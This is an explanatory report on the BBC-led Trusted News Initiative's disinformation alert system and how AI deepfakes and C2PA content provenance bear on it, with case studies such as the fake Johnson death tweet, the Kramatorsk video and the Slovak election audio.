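# The Trusted News Initiative and AI-generated deepfakes

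## What the Trusted News Initiative is and how its alerts work

The Trusted News Initiative (TNI) is a BBC-led partnership of news organisations and technology companies whose members warn one another about dangerous disinformation. It was formed in 2019 in response to crude fakes, which were opinion polls with BBC branding added, and its warning system is well suited to that sort of forgery. AI can now imitate a politician's voice saying things the politician never said. From 2023, when the subject came up at the TNI's public conference, people in and around the partnership were asking what this would mean for their work.

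*Disinformation* is false information that somebody spreads in order to deceive, while *misinformation* is false information that somebody passes on without meaning harm. In the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2023), the MP John Nicolson contrasted someone in a pub who repeats a friend's doubts about a vaccine with someone who goes on television to spread anti-vaccine propaganda on purpose. *Imposter content* is false material carrying the name or logo of a real news organisation.

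*Generative AI* is AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request. *Synthetic media* means images, audio, video or text made or altered with AI, whether or not the maker meant to deceive anyone. A *deepfake* is synthetic media that convincingly shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. A fake clip of a BBC newsreader announcing a coup would be both a deepfake and imposter content. A forged screenshot of a BBC headline would also be imposter content, but it can be made without AI.

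### Origin and members

Jessica Cecil, who founded the TNI after a long career at the BBC, traces it to India's 2019 general election. In Avid's podcast episode *Making the Media S2E11 with Jessica Cecil* (2022), she described fake polls that circulated on Facebook under BBC branding and showed one party or another well ahead. The BBC could only issue press releases disowning them. It had no quick way to reach Facebook, and no way to tell other newsrooms that the polls were fake while voters were still deciding.

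That summer the BBC convened a "Trusted News Summit". Attendees included the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, an association of public broadcasters), Facebook, Google, the Financial Times, The Hindu, The Wall Street Journal and First Draft (which worked on misinformation), according to the EBU's *New collaboration steps up fight against disinformation* (2019). Other partners were the news agencies AFP and Reuters, CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft, Twitter and the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. Twitter may have joined slightly later than the rest, since the BBC's *New collaboration steps up fight against disinformation* (2019) describes the broadcaster as still only "consulting" the company about working together.

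The agreement was called the Trusted News Charter. In Cartt.ca's *CBC/Radio-Canada joins global media fight against disinformation*, the Canadian broadcaster described it as a commitment to collaborate on authenticating sources, civic information and media education, among other things. The public announcement of 7 September 2019 listed an early warning system first, and also included plans for a joint media education campaign, a common way of explaining how and where to vote, and shared learning around big elections. The partners said they would run "fire drill" tests before putting any of this into use.

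Online accounts often misstate who ran the TNI. Tony Hall was the BBC's director-general at the time of the 2019 summit, which some accounts wrongly say Tim Davie chaired. Hall still held the post when he chaired another TNI summit in 2020, which led to the announcement published that July in the EBU's *Trusted News Initiative steps up global fight against disinformation* (2020). Davie chaired a later summit, whose results appeared that December in the EBU's *Trusted News Initiative to combat spread of harmful vaccine disinformation* (2020). Cecil was the BBC's project director for the TNI in early 2021, and some accounts still call her its director, but by May 2022 Avid was introducing her as a former BBC executive. In MediaCat's 2023 interview, *Collaboration against disinformation*, she said she could no longer speak for the TNI, so her comments there about AI are her own opinion.

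The membership has changed over time. The Associated Press and The Washington Post joined in July 2020. The Wall Street Journal was still a partner that month but was off the list by December. The Paris Peace Forum's *Trusted news initiative* (2020) has a longer list that includes the LA Times and two South African titles, Daily Maverick and the Mail & Guardian. AIB's *The Trusted News Initiative creates Asia-Pacific network* (2022), a reprint of a BBC press release, lists sixteen partners, none of them those three. The big technology companies (Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter) are on all of these lists, though Meta appears under its old name, Facebook, in the earlier ones.

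In that November 2022 release, the TNI announced its first regional network. The seven new members were ABC and SBS in Australia, the Indian Express and NDTV in India, Dawn in Pakistan, Kompas in Indonesia and NHK in Japan. Google's programme for supporting journalism paid for training in handling disinformation. The new members were to share information about the region with each other, pass what they learned to the wider TNI, and use the same alert arrangements as the other members.

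### From spotting a falsehood to acting on it

When a member comes across a falsehood, it has to decide whether the falsehood is serious enough for an alert. The threshold, in the July 2020 wording that the EBU published, is "an immediate threat to life or to the integrity of the election". Cecil, in *BBC Trusted News Initiative on how publishers can fight disinformation* (2021), added that the material must also have the potential to go viral. On a plain reading of "immediate", a falsehood that might do damage over several years would not qualify.

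If the falsehood passes, the member warns the others. Platforms then promptly review the content under their own rules, and publishers take care not to repeat it by accident. Nobody in the TNI can order a member to delete a post or drop a story. Cecil wrote in 2021 that decisions about alerts sit "at arm's length from editorial decision making" and that no journalism is ever muzzled as a result. Publishers now suing TNI members under US antitrust law dispute this.

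Cecil told Avid that one difficulty was defining the most dangerous disinformation precisely enough for members to recognise the "break-glass moments" when they should alert each other. The other was building the alerts into members' daily workflows so that the people who received a warning could act on it.

Cecil's standard example of a falsehood that qualified is the claim, early in the pandemic, that 5G phone masts were linked to Covid-19. People attacked masts that the emergency services depended on, so the threat to life was plausible. Cecil accepted that people who believed the claim might be sincere. Although the TNI always describes its target as disinformation, the threshold is based on harm, and members do not have to establish that anyone meant to deceive, which would be close to impossible at the speed they want to work.

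The rules for imposter content are less clear. In July 2020 the partners said that alerts would "also" flag material falsely claiming to come from trusted news brands, which suggests a separate ground for an alert. But they ended the same announcement by saying that the whole framework relates only to disinformation that threatens life or the electoral process. A forged BBC page advertising a worthless investment would therefore qualify only if imposter content is a separate ground.

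The BBC's disinformation team has a similar but separate test for what it investigates and publishes. Rebecca Skippage, who led the team, told the House of Commons committee that her rule of thumb was "scale and severity", meaning how widely a claim was spreading and whether it put lives, health, democracy or public order at risk. She also worried daily about amplification, since a debunk from an outlet as large as the BBC can introduce a rumour to people who had never heard it. A warning between members avoids that problem because the public does not see it.

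At first the members ran the system for particular events. According to the EBU, by the end of 2020 they had used it in the 2019 British general election, the 2020 elections in Taiwan and Myanmar, and the American presidential election. Their commitment for the American vote covered the month before polling day. They extended alerts to Covid-19 in March 2020 and turned to vaccines that December. The EBU called the election alerts a success but gave no figures for the number of warnings or their results, so the best available evidence is the one case that several people described at the time.

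### The false report of Boris Johnson's death

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, went into hospital with Covid-19 on Sunday 5 April 2020 and into intensive care on the Monday night. A Twitter account calling itself BBC Breaking News then announced that he had died. Full Fact (2020), a British fact-checking charity, noted that the fake account had no blue tick and used the handle @BBCbreaki instead of the real @BBCBreaking. The tweet got more than 600 retweets in under half an hour, according to Dunya News' *Tweet claiming Boris Johnson's death from coronavirus is fake* (2020), and Full Fact found that verified journalists in Canada and Australia had shared it. In Pakistan, the television channel Dawn News ran the story in its tickers, according to the Free Press Journal's *Boris Johnson dead?* (2020). Information Security Buzz reported that the channel later apologised on air.

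Cecil told MediaCat that a TNI partner alerted the BBC to the tweet, and the BBC immediately shared the information across the network, which included Twitter. Twitter quickly took the tweet down. The Pakistani broadcast was brief, and Cecil credits the prompt action with keeping the damage small.

In written evidence to MPs that April, the BBC (2020) described the events somewhat differently. It credited BBC Monitoring, its service for tracking media around the world, with a major role in spotting the account, and said that the Delhi team had noticed the item on Dawn's channel. That passage does not mention a TNI alert, though the document describes the alert system elsewhere. Both versions can be true, since a partner may have raised the alarm while BBC Monitoring was doing the tracing. The EBU was already citing the hoax as a TNI success in July 2020, so Cecil did not invent the TNI's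 part years later. It is unclear how much the alert helped, because none of these sources gives the time of the alert or of the tweet's removal. Twitter deleted the tweet for breaking its rules, and might have done so just as fast after an ordinary complaint from the BBC.

The tweet is also a slightly odd example of the threshold, because no election was under way and it is hard to say whose life it immediately threatened, although Cecil thought it could have caused chaos. It fits better as imposter content, or under the looser terms the TNI had adopted eleven days earlier. According to Cambridge Wireless' *Trusted News Initiative announces plans to tackle harmful Coronavirus disinformation* (2020), those terms extended the TNI's work to "false and potentially harmful" information about the virus. Members seem to have applied the threshold somewhat flexibly.

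Dawn was not a TNI member in April 2020, so it would not have received any alert. It joined two and a half years later with the Asia-Pacific network.

### When the fake is a voice or a video

Exposing @BBCbreaki took no special skills, because the BBC knows what it has published and can disown a forgery almost at once. Another forgery, a fake BBC article, linked Robert Peston, the political editor of the rival broadcaster ITV, to an investment scheme. In Full Fact's *Fake ‘BBC article’ falsely claims Robert Peston sued over promoting investment scheme*, a BBC spokesperson confirmed that the article was fake. AI does not change this much. If somebody clones a newsreader's face and voice and adds a BBC logo, the BBC can still check the clip against its own output.

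Suppose instead that the fake is an audio recording, supposedly made in secret at a private dinner, in which a candidate talks about rigging the vote. It surfaces two days before polling. Members would easily notice it but would struggle to show that it was false, because there is no publisher to call. The candidate's denial would prove little, since a candidate would probably deny a genuine recording too. Listening closely may not help either. Cecil told MediaCat that a reasonably well-informed person could once spot disinformation to some extent, and that generative AI had ended that. Project Origin, a TNI-backed scheme for marking authentic news content, would help a viewer confirm that a real BBC clip came from the BBC, but nobody puts such a mark on a secret recording.

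Anonymous audio caused problems before voice cloning. In 2020 a voice note circulated on WhatsApp in which a woman passed on medical tips from a colleague's friend at a hospital in Gran Canaria. It carried no logo, so no news organisation could disown it. The BBC checked the tips and found no scientific basis for the claims that sunlight neutralises the virus or that regular sips of warm water kill it. This worked because anyone can look up medical claims. When a recording is presented as something a particular person said in private, there may be no other evidence to check it against.

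The threshold is easier to apply here. If a recording of a candidate plotting fraud is released just before a vote, a member could see within minutes that it threatens the integrity of the election if it is fake, but might need days to work out whether it is. The member therefore has to choose between warning the others early, about a recording that could turn out to be genuine, and waiting for proof until the warning is useless. The TNI's public descriptions of the system, from 2019 to 2022, cover only disinformation that members have already discovered and include no rule for this case.

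Members send warnings about deepfakes the same way as before, but deciding how to act on them is harder. Twitter could readily delete @BBCbreaki because the account was plainly impersonating someone else. If a platform removes a disputed recording, it may hide real evidence of wrongdoing from voters, but if it leaves the recording up, it may help a forger. Editors must decide whether to report on the recording, and may hold back a true story. Each member decides alone, so the same alert could easily lead one platform to take the recording down and another to leave it up.

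## Why members saw generative AI as a threat, and what they proposed

Generative AI took up little of the Trust in News conference on 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The programme, which the disinformation research company CheckFirst put online, lists about eight hours of talks in Delhi and London. The last session was a 20-minute conversation between Rebecca Skippage and Henry Ajder, an outside expert on deepfakes, titled "What happens to trusted news if we can't believe anything we see?" It followed a 40-minute panel on provenance, meaning verifiable records of who published a piece of media and how it was changed. Two sessions on elections totalled 85 minutes, and neither description mentions AI.

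The BBC's Blue Room, an in-house technology team, also spent an hour over lunch and another after the last talk demonstrating how to create synthetic media. The main run of talks included one hour on AI and provenance.

The arguments about AI came from individuals. Ajder was a guest, and Deborah Turness, then chief executive of BBC News, was describing the BBC's plans. Jessica Cecil, who spoke a few months later, had left the TNI.

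### Fakes without visible flaws

According to the Reuters Institute's *Engaging audiences in the age of ChatGPT*, Ajder said that as "flaws are trained out", fact-checkers would start to struggle too, though so far people had mostly used the tools for satire and entertainment. A checker who knows that image generators draw bad hands can reject a picture in seconds. Once developers fix the hands, the checker has to look for another sign, and eventually there may be none that a person can see.

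Other speakers that day described checking footage against other evidence. Philip Chetwynd of AFP and Belén López Garrido of the EBU compared footage from Ukraine with satellite images, metadata and reporting on the ground. The BBC's Persian service did much the same with videos of protests in Iran, where it could not send reporters. These checks can expose even a flawless fake of a street protest, because the real street may look different or it may have been raining at the time.

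But the checks are slow, and Ajder warned that "disinformation loves a vacuum". They are also little use for a secret audio recording. Software might help, but BBC engineers were not relying on it. *Media Provenance* (Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, 2024) said that neither people nor organisations could detect fabrication consistently enough for broadcast, and recommended also marking genuine material.

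### Confidence in journalism

Turness was more worried about the audience. "What is happening right now is nothing short of frightening," she told the conference, Murphy reports in *AI poses threat to public confidence in journalism*. She said AI was speeding up disinformation, and people who constantly saw it in their feeds could lose confidence in real reporting too. To show the audience how the BBC checks its material, she announced a "forensic journalism hub" in the newsroom, whose staff would verify video and sound from around the world and explain their work on air.

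Fakes damaged news organisations in this way before generative AI. McCarthy (2022), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, described a Russian representative to the United Nations who warned of "lies and fakes" in the mainstream media. The representative's evidence was two tweets from accounts impersonating CNN, which the representative used to accuse CNN itself of lying.

It is harder to say how much AI adds to distrust of the news. Gallup found that 32% of Americans trusted the mass media in 2023, eight points fewer than in 2020, according to *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues. Turness's account of how AI could make things worse is plausible, but the decline is not evidence for it, because most of that period came before ChatGPT.

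A year later she made the same case to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, saying that deepfakes and disinformation made trust harder to earn and keep, and that audiences now "do not believe without evidence" (*The future of news*, 2024). By then the BBC had pooled its fact-checkers in a unit called BBC Verify, which looks like the hub she had promised. Her deputy, Jonathan Munro, gave the example of AI-made photos of Donald Trump with young black voters, which the BBC programme *Panorama* had just debunked.

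The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, was not sure that BBC Verify was working. She pointed to recent criticism of the eyewitnesses behind its report on deaths around an aid convoy in Gaza. Turness defended the report and said early research showed that audiences welcomed the unit. The exchange exposed a problem with her remedy, because a newsroom that names its evidence also gives its critics something specific to attack.

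### Readers who cannot tell

Cecil based her proposal on her view that even well-informed readers could no longer spot fakes. She told MediaCat in mid-2023 that media education still mattered but would not be enough.

A 2021 experiment supports her. Andrew Lewis of Oxford University showed people a high-quality deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise among genuine videos. Viewers were no more likely to notice something odd in the deepfake than in the real clips. Even when Lewis warned them that one of the videos was altered, most could not pick it out. The Royal Society's *Generative AI, content provenance and a public service internet* summarises the 2022 workshop where Lewis presented the results. Deepfakes have improved a lot since, so viewers would probably do no better now.

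Cecil concluded from this that technology companies, AI companies and newsrooms should develop ways to detect fakes together and warn one another quickly. The TNI already worked largely this way, but including AI companies was new. Its big technology members were building generative AI themselves, but specialists such as OpenAI were not on its published lists. Cecil thought regulation was crucial but too slow to keep up, and it stops at national borders. She preferred "loose alliances" that concentrate on the worst cases to a single arbiter of truth. She also wanted members to use AI tools to find dangerous material sooner, with British and American elections due in 2024.

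Her account of the problem is more convincing than her solution. If readers cannot spot a fake, somebody else has to, and the BBC's own engineers doubted that detection was good enough. An AI company could check whether its own system produced a file, which a newsroom cannot do. But this check would require the company to keep records or mark its output, and would miss fakes from models that people download and run themselves. Faster sharing would also mean that mistakes spread more quickly.

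Cecil, who by 2026 had founded Athena, a publication about disinformation, begins *What it takes to fight increasingly sophisticated, AI-powered disinformation campaigns* (2026) with organised operations rather than individual clips. Iran has been accused of creating a "stable of fake journalists", and OpenAI reported that a Russian operation had recruited unwitting researchers in Latin America to run a front think tank. Better-educated readers would not easily catch these operations, nor would a deepfake detector, since the researchers are real people. However, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence yet that fully autonomous groups of AI agents are running influence operations at scale. It also found that the components are advancing fast and becoming easier to get.

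### Marking what is genuine

Provenance avoids the detection problem by having publishers mark their real output. The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft and The New York Times started Project Origin in 2019 to work out how to do this. In July 2020 the TNI "agreed to engage with" the project, according to the announcement on the EBU's site, a weaker commitment than promising to use it. The partners then described a digital watermark that degrades when someone manipulates the content, with a small coloured indicator for viewers. They expected it to warn of fakes automatically "if it is widely adopted".

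Project Origin soon joined with a similar group led by Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, to form the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA publishes an open standard that uses fingerprints and signatures.

When the BBC signs a video, its software first runs the file through a *hash function*, which turns any file into a short number called a hash. The standard allows SHA2-256, for example, which produces 256 bits whether the video lasts ten seconds or an hour. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash. The software writes the video's hash into a record called a *manifest*, along with statements such as where and when someone shot the video, then signs the manifest with a private cryptographic key that only the BBC holds.

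A viewer's software does the same calculation on the copy it received and compares the result with the fingerprint in the manifest. If the two differ, somebody has changed the video. The software also checks the signature with a matching public key. If that check fails, either somebody has changed the manifest or the BBC did not sign it. Manifests can link to earlier ones, so a viewer could in principle trace an edited report back to the camera.

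This depends on knowing that the key belongs to the BBC. A certificate from an outside authority confirms that it does, and the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, keeps a list of publishers whose identity it has verified. The first five were the BBC, CBC, AFP and the German broadcasters WDR and DW. The certificates confirm a publisher's identity and do not assess its editorial position.

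### The fake BBC report on Kramatorsk

On 8 April 2022 a missile killed more than 50 people at a railway station in Kramatorsk, in eastern Ukraine. Five days later a video lasting 1 minute 27 seconds appeared online with an animated BBC logo. It blamed Ukraine, claiming that the missile's serial number matched those of a Ukrainian brigade. A Ukrainian fact-checking group had debunked that claim three days before the video appeared, so the forger's main addition was the BBC's name.

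*Russian War Report* (2022), by DFRLab, a research group at the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, traced the video or screenshots of it to at least 30 Telegram channels. Some presented it as the BBC admitting Ukraine's guilt. Russian state television also showed it. According to Overeem's *Video claiming ‘Ukraine responsible for train station attack’*, AFP's fact-checker found two Chinese-language posts with more than 119,000 and 170,000 views.

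The forger carelessly left mistakes in the English, placed the logo too low, used the spelling "Zelenskyy" instead of the BBC's, and included graphic pictures without the usual warning. Nothing suggests that the forger used AI, but a language model would now correct the English and could follow the BBC's spelling if asked.

The BBC said on Twitter that the video was fake and that it was trying to have the video removed. Laura Ellis, the BBC's head of technology forecasting, later told IBC, a broadcasting trade organisation, that "the only thing we could do was tweet denials". She said this was when some colleagues realised they needed to do more.

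If the BBC had been signing its videos, the forger could not have produced a valid BBC signature without the BBC's private key. Copying the manifest from a genuine BBC report would also have failed, because its fingerprint would not have matched the fake video. The forger's obvious option would have been to publish the fake without a manifest, and viewers would have had to notice that it was missing.

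A missing signature helps viewers spot a fake only if genuine BBC reports reliably carry one when they reach the viewer, and in April 2022 they did not. Even if they had, Telegram and Weibo would have had to preserve and display the manifests. A platform that recompresses a video changes the file and may discard the manifest, so a real BBC report could arrive without one, just like the fake. Screenshots carry no manifest from the original video, and viewers of Russian state television would have seen no indicator.

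On 7 April, the same week, the state channel Rossiya 24 showed two men wrapping a mannequin in tape and said that Ukrainian soldiers were preparing to pass it off as a corpse. DFRLab reported that the footage came from the set of a television series near St Petersburg. If Rossiya 24 had signed its broadcast, the signature would have been valid even though the claim was wrong, because it would have confirmed only that the channel aired the footage. A signed original from the set, with its date and location, might have exposed the mistake, but only if everyone who shared the clip had kept the record attached.

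People at the Royal Society workshop, which the BBC co-hosted, foresaw that viewers might read a provenance label as a mark of truth, and then distrust honest footage from an old phone that cannot attach one. People with something to hide could exploit that distrust to dismiss genuine evidence. Some participants also feared that rich news organisations would form "knowledge cartels".

Sources face a risk as well. In August 2026, Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, discussed a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker enters her name and email address when she installs her editing software, and later wants to pass footage to reporters anonymously. If the software writes those details into the file, she may identify herself without realising it.

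### Whether labels change what people think

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports the earliest of the main experiments, in which 595 people in the United States and Britain viewed social media content. Provenance information helped them recognise manipulated content, but it often lowered trust, including in credible sources.

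Bevan and colleagues describe early BBC research based on a survey of 200 people and 15 interviews. Of those surveyed, 89% agreed that showing the information was useful. It mostly did not affect trust but increased it in some cases, notably among people who did not use the BBC. Without labels, people trusted pictures from members of the public more than professional news photographs, and labels removed the difference.

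In March 2024 the BBC began a live trial on its news website, starting with a story about armed gangs storming a prison in Haiti. *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* (Marcus, 2024) explains that most pictures from the public arrive without a C2PA record, so the BBC signed a record of its journalists' checks instead. Readers could open a panel under the picture to see how BBC Verify had authenticated it. Trattner and colleagues cite a BBC study in which labels on the site increased trust among 83% of participants, and 96% found them useful. Those figures are much more positive than the earlier survey's, but the BBC was studying its own brand.

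Trattner and colleagues ran a far larger test in late 2024, with 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Each person saw six news previews, three from a trusted source such as the BBC and three from a less trusted one such as The Sun. The pictures came with no label, only a logo, a short description of the source, or a full account that included how the publisher had verified the picture. Participants rated their trust in the source on a seven-point scale.

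| Label | Change in trust, compared with no label |
|---|---|
| Logo alone | +0.13 |
| Source details | +0.29 |
| Full account | +0.50 |

The average without a label was 3.91, so half a point is a modest gain. The less trusted sources gained slightly more than the trusted ones. In the United States the logo alone made no difference.

This is good evidence that detailed labels make people think better of the publisher. The experiment did not test whether labels help people catch a fake, because every picture was genuine. Trust rose even though the researchers made up some of the details where the real ones were unavailable and used placeholder text for the edits. That was a reasonable way to run the experiment, but the result suggests that people respond to what a label looks like. A forger can draw a convincing label without any cryptography, so people need software to check the signature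 for them.

### How far adoption had got by 2026

By March 2024, Google had joined C2PA's steering committee, OpenAI had become a member and Meta was considering using the standard, according to Marcus. So some of the AI companies Cecil wanted to involve took part, though through C2PA rather than the TNI.

Newsrooms have adopted C2PA slowly. The most ambitious plan is Norway's Reynir project, which set out to get C2PA into 80% of newsrooms by the end of 2026. The BBC's Parnall, an author of the 2024 paper, was more cautious. In TVBEurope's *Power to the people*, Parnall said "We're all taking small steps at this point" while discussing a Sony camcorder that was possibly the first for news crews to sign video as it records.

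AFP tested the technology during the 2024 American election, but in September 2026 it was still working on a trial version for video. 久遠 (2026) reported in the Japanese trade press that the trial version should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, in *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ*. Japanese stations cannot carry C2PA records in their over-the-air signal, according to 小寺 (2026) in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*. 小寺, writing about a provenance summit in Tokyo, also reports that people had hoped C2PA would expose fakes but now look to it more to prove that real footage is real.

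TNI members have done much of this work outside the TNI. CEPIC's *Announcing the IPTC Media Provenance Summit, Toronto, 16 April 2026* (2026) lists the BBC, AFP and the EBU among the organisers of the previous year's provenance meetings, and Reuters as the host of the next one. It does not name the TNI among the organisers.

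## Deepfakes in the 2024 elections and the partnership's public record

The TNI publicly announced its alerts for the 2020 American election, as the EBU reported at the time. Web searches found no TNI statement, meeting or conference from 2024, when Britain, India, the United States and the European Union all held elections. The last Trust in News conference on record was in March 2023.

Members may still have sent alerts, but they keep these confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the partnership dealt with any deepfakes in 2024, the election year Cecil had been worried about.

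The Thomson Reuters Foundation's 2024 "Trust Conference" is easy to confuse with the TNI's event. One of its speakers, Jeff Allen of the think tank Integrity Institute, said that layoffs had gutted technology companies' election teams around the world, according to the Reuters Institute's *Trust Conference 2024* (2024). If Allen was right, the layoffs were a problem for the TNI too, because an alert is useless if nobody at the platform can act on it.

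### What members did under other names

Google, Meta and Microsoft made their public promises about deepfakes in a separate agreement, announced on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. According to the agreement, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), more than four billion people in over 40 countries were due to vote that year. Twenty technology companies signed at first, and the conference now puts the number at 27. They promised to work together on tools for detecting deceptive AI content about elections, deal with such content on their platforms, educate the public and be open about their work.

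The accord is narrower in scope than the TNI because it covers only AI-made content. It would have covered the fake BBC polls that led to the TNI only if someone had used AI to make them. It is broader in that its signatories included specialist AI companies such as ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software. Cecil had wanted AI companies and newsrooms to work together, but the accord was an agreement among technology companies.

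In September 2024 the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) described what the signatories had done. Google had extended SynthID, its invisible watermark for AI-made material, to text, audio, images and video. YouTube now required people to disclose realistic synthetic content when they uploaded it, and put a more prominent label on election videos. Meta had started labelling AI images made with other companies' tools. ElevenLabs said it could trace a cloned voice back to the customer who made it.

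It is hard to know how much of this was due to the accord. Meta began requiring political advertisers to disclose their use of AI in January 2024, a month before the accord was signed in Munich. Shortly before the American vote, Meta said it was moving its "AI info" label into a menu for content that AI had only edited, which made the label easier to miss.

The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable" and complained that they included no way to measure progress. The update did little to address this. Google and Meta listed policies and tools, but neither said how many election deepfakes it had found or removed. Neither mentioned the TNI, although both named other groups they worked with.

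The closest thing to Cecil's proposal was in India, where the Deepfakes Analysis Unit ran a tipline for the public to send in suspicious clips. The unit shared its analysis with 12 media organisations that check facts in several Indian languages. It also reported misuse to ElevenLabs, which banned a series of users for making synthetic voices to spread misinformation, according to the unit's account for the World Economic Forum (2024). This is a small piece of evidence that warning an AI company can get results. During the election, the unit saw fewer deepfakes than videos altered with synthetic audio. It also saw many "cheapfakes", which are misleading clips made with ordinary editing.

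Public broadcasters issued their own joint statement that autumn. CBC/Radio-Canada presented its *Ottawa Declaration* (2024) on 9 October at an international conference of public broadcasters, with the support of the Public Media Alliance, whose members include the BBC and Australia's ABC. Signatories committed to using AI responsibly, checking where news material comes from, and supporting media literacy, wide access to news and civil debate. They also called on social media platforms to put safeguards in place against disinformation and "impostor content".

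The platforms are partners in the TNI and receive its warnings, whereas in Ottawa the broadcasters were making demands of them. The declaration's five commitments do not include an alert system. The announcement does not mention the TNI either, though CBC/Radio-Canada names the partnership in its own AI principles.

### How many deepfakes went viral

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, followed the British, French and European Parliament elections in June and July 2024. They confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined, according to the IET (2024), a professional body for engineers. The researchers found no evidence that these cases had meaningfully affected the results.

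Sam Stockwell, who led the research, gave MPs two reasons in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* in January 2025. The first was that there was little misleading AI content compared with, for example, false statements by politicians and influencers. The second was that people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with the message, so the fakes hardened existing views instead of winning over undecided voters.

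Carr and Köhler (2024) also thought the fears had been exaggerated, concluding in *AI-pocalypse Now?* that AI disinformation campaigns had been "both less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected". Their examples include phone calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged Americans not to vote. In Taiwan, deepfake videos promoted a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Microsoft called the Chinese operation behind the videos the first case it had confirmed of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. People quickly exposed both deceptions.

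According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2024), the Turing researchers found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of viral AI disinformation in the American campaign than in the European elections. The European numbers should therefore not be treated as typical of the whole year.

Stockwell told MPs that the researchers had found their British cases by monitoring "open-source literature", meaning published material such as news reports. To be counted, a deepfake therefore had to go viral, and somebody had to notice it, work out that it was AI-made and write about it. Stockwell's references show how much this depended on journalists. Australia's ABC had investigated pro-Russian Facebook pages, and the BBC had exposed a network on X that smeared the Labour politician Wes Streeting with deepfakes. Both broadcasters belong to the TNI, but they published these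 investigations as their own journalism.

A similar study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, *Beyond disinformation and deepfakes*, also relied on news reports. Its researchers acknowledged that they were unlikely to find everything behind the scenes and might pick up only what journalists considered newsworthy. Checking the platforms directly has become harder. As the LSE (2025) explained, people see personalised feeds in private. X has severely cut researchers' access to its data and raised the price, while Meta has closed CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to study posts on its platforms.

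A count also gives every case equal weight, whether a hundred thousand people saw the clip or ten million did. In an earlier study, the Turing researchers compared candidates' actual and expected results to look for effects on votes. Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* reports that they found limited evidence that AI had kept any candidate from winning. That comparison might reveal a big upset, but it could not detect a deepfake that changed the votes of half a percent of voters, because forecasts are often wrong by more than that.

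### The Slovak recording

People most often cite a case from before 2024 as proof of the danger. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio clip appeared in which the pro-European candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss election fraud with a well-known journalist. Both quickly said it was fake. Slovak law bans the media from discussing election developments just before a vote, so the clip spread when news organisations were least able to respond. Šimečka had been ahead in the polls but lost to Robert Fico, who opposed sanctions on Russia and wanted to end military aid to Ukraine. Some commentators called it the first election "swung by deepfakes".

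De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, that this explanation is too simple. Šimečka may never have been ahead. Many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and would not talk to them, so the exit polls probably understated Fico's vote. Exit pollsters also question people who have just voted, and by then the clip had been circulating for two days, so the polls should already have reflected any votes it changed.

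De Nadal and Jančárik also point out that Fico already had plenty of support. Almost four in five Slovaks saw Russia as their traditional Slavic brother, and pro-Kremlin websites had been active since at least 2010. Only 18% trusted the government before the election, and more than half the population believed disinformation about election manipulation. The clip would have sounded plausible to these people, but many of them probably would not have voted for Šimečka anyway.

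All this makes it easy to explain Fico's victory without the deepfake. It does not show that the deepfake had no effect, and De Nadal and Jančárik do not say that it does. The recording probably did not decide the election, but nobody has measured how many people changed their vote or stayed at home because of it, so its effect is unknown.

De Nadal and Jančárik also criticize people who dismiss deepfakes. The clip seems to have circulated widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels, and spread through messaging apps is hard to measure. Fico kept quiet about it, but other prominent politicians shared it. Scholars already worried about the "liar's dividend", the advantage a liar gets when people are so used to fakes that they doubt real evidence. De Nadal and Jančárik add the opposite risk, that a politician spreads a deepfake while claiming to believe it is genuine.

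This would have been a difficult case for the TNI's alerts. The claim clearly threatened the integrity of the election, and because both speakers had denied it, members could have sent a warning quickly. But Telegram was not a partner, so an alert would not have reached the company. The rule against election coverage, which already stopped Slovak newsrooms from repeating the claim, would also have stopped them from debunking it. Partner platforms would have had to decide, two days before a vote, whether to remove a recording that politicians were sharing.

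### Harm that a count of viral fakes can miss

Local elections may be more vulnerable than national ones. Stockwell told MPs that voters may be more open-minded about candidates in smaller contests, while fewer fact-checkers and election officials are watching for harmful content. A fake recording of a council candidate could reach a few thousand people in one town and change the result without going viral. The Turing researchers reported no such case in Britain, so it remains a plausible risk. The TNI is not well placed to deal with it, because its main members are large national and international organisations, and a local fake might not meet Cecil's requirement that disinformation be capable of going viral.

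Some deepfakes do damage whether or not they affect the vote. During the British campaign, people made deepfake pornography of women politicians, and several of the women said it left them distressed and feeling sick. Stockwell warned that more cases could put women off standing for office.

The effect on trust is harder to measure. In an article by Pennington that also cited the Turing counts, Tami Hoffman of the British news producer ITN asked, "What happens when people just don't believe what they see?" Stockwell's team found people online who could not tell whether election material was authentic, and voters who mistook genuine political content for AI. These observations support Hoffman's worry, but they do not show how common the confusion was or whether it was growing.

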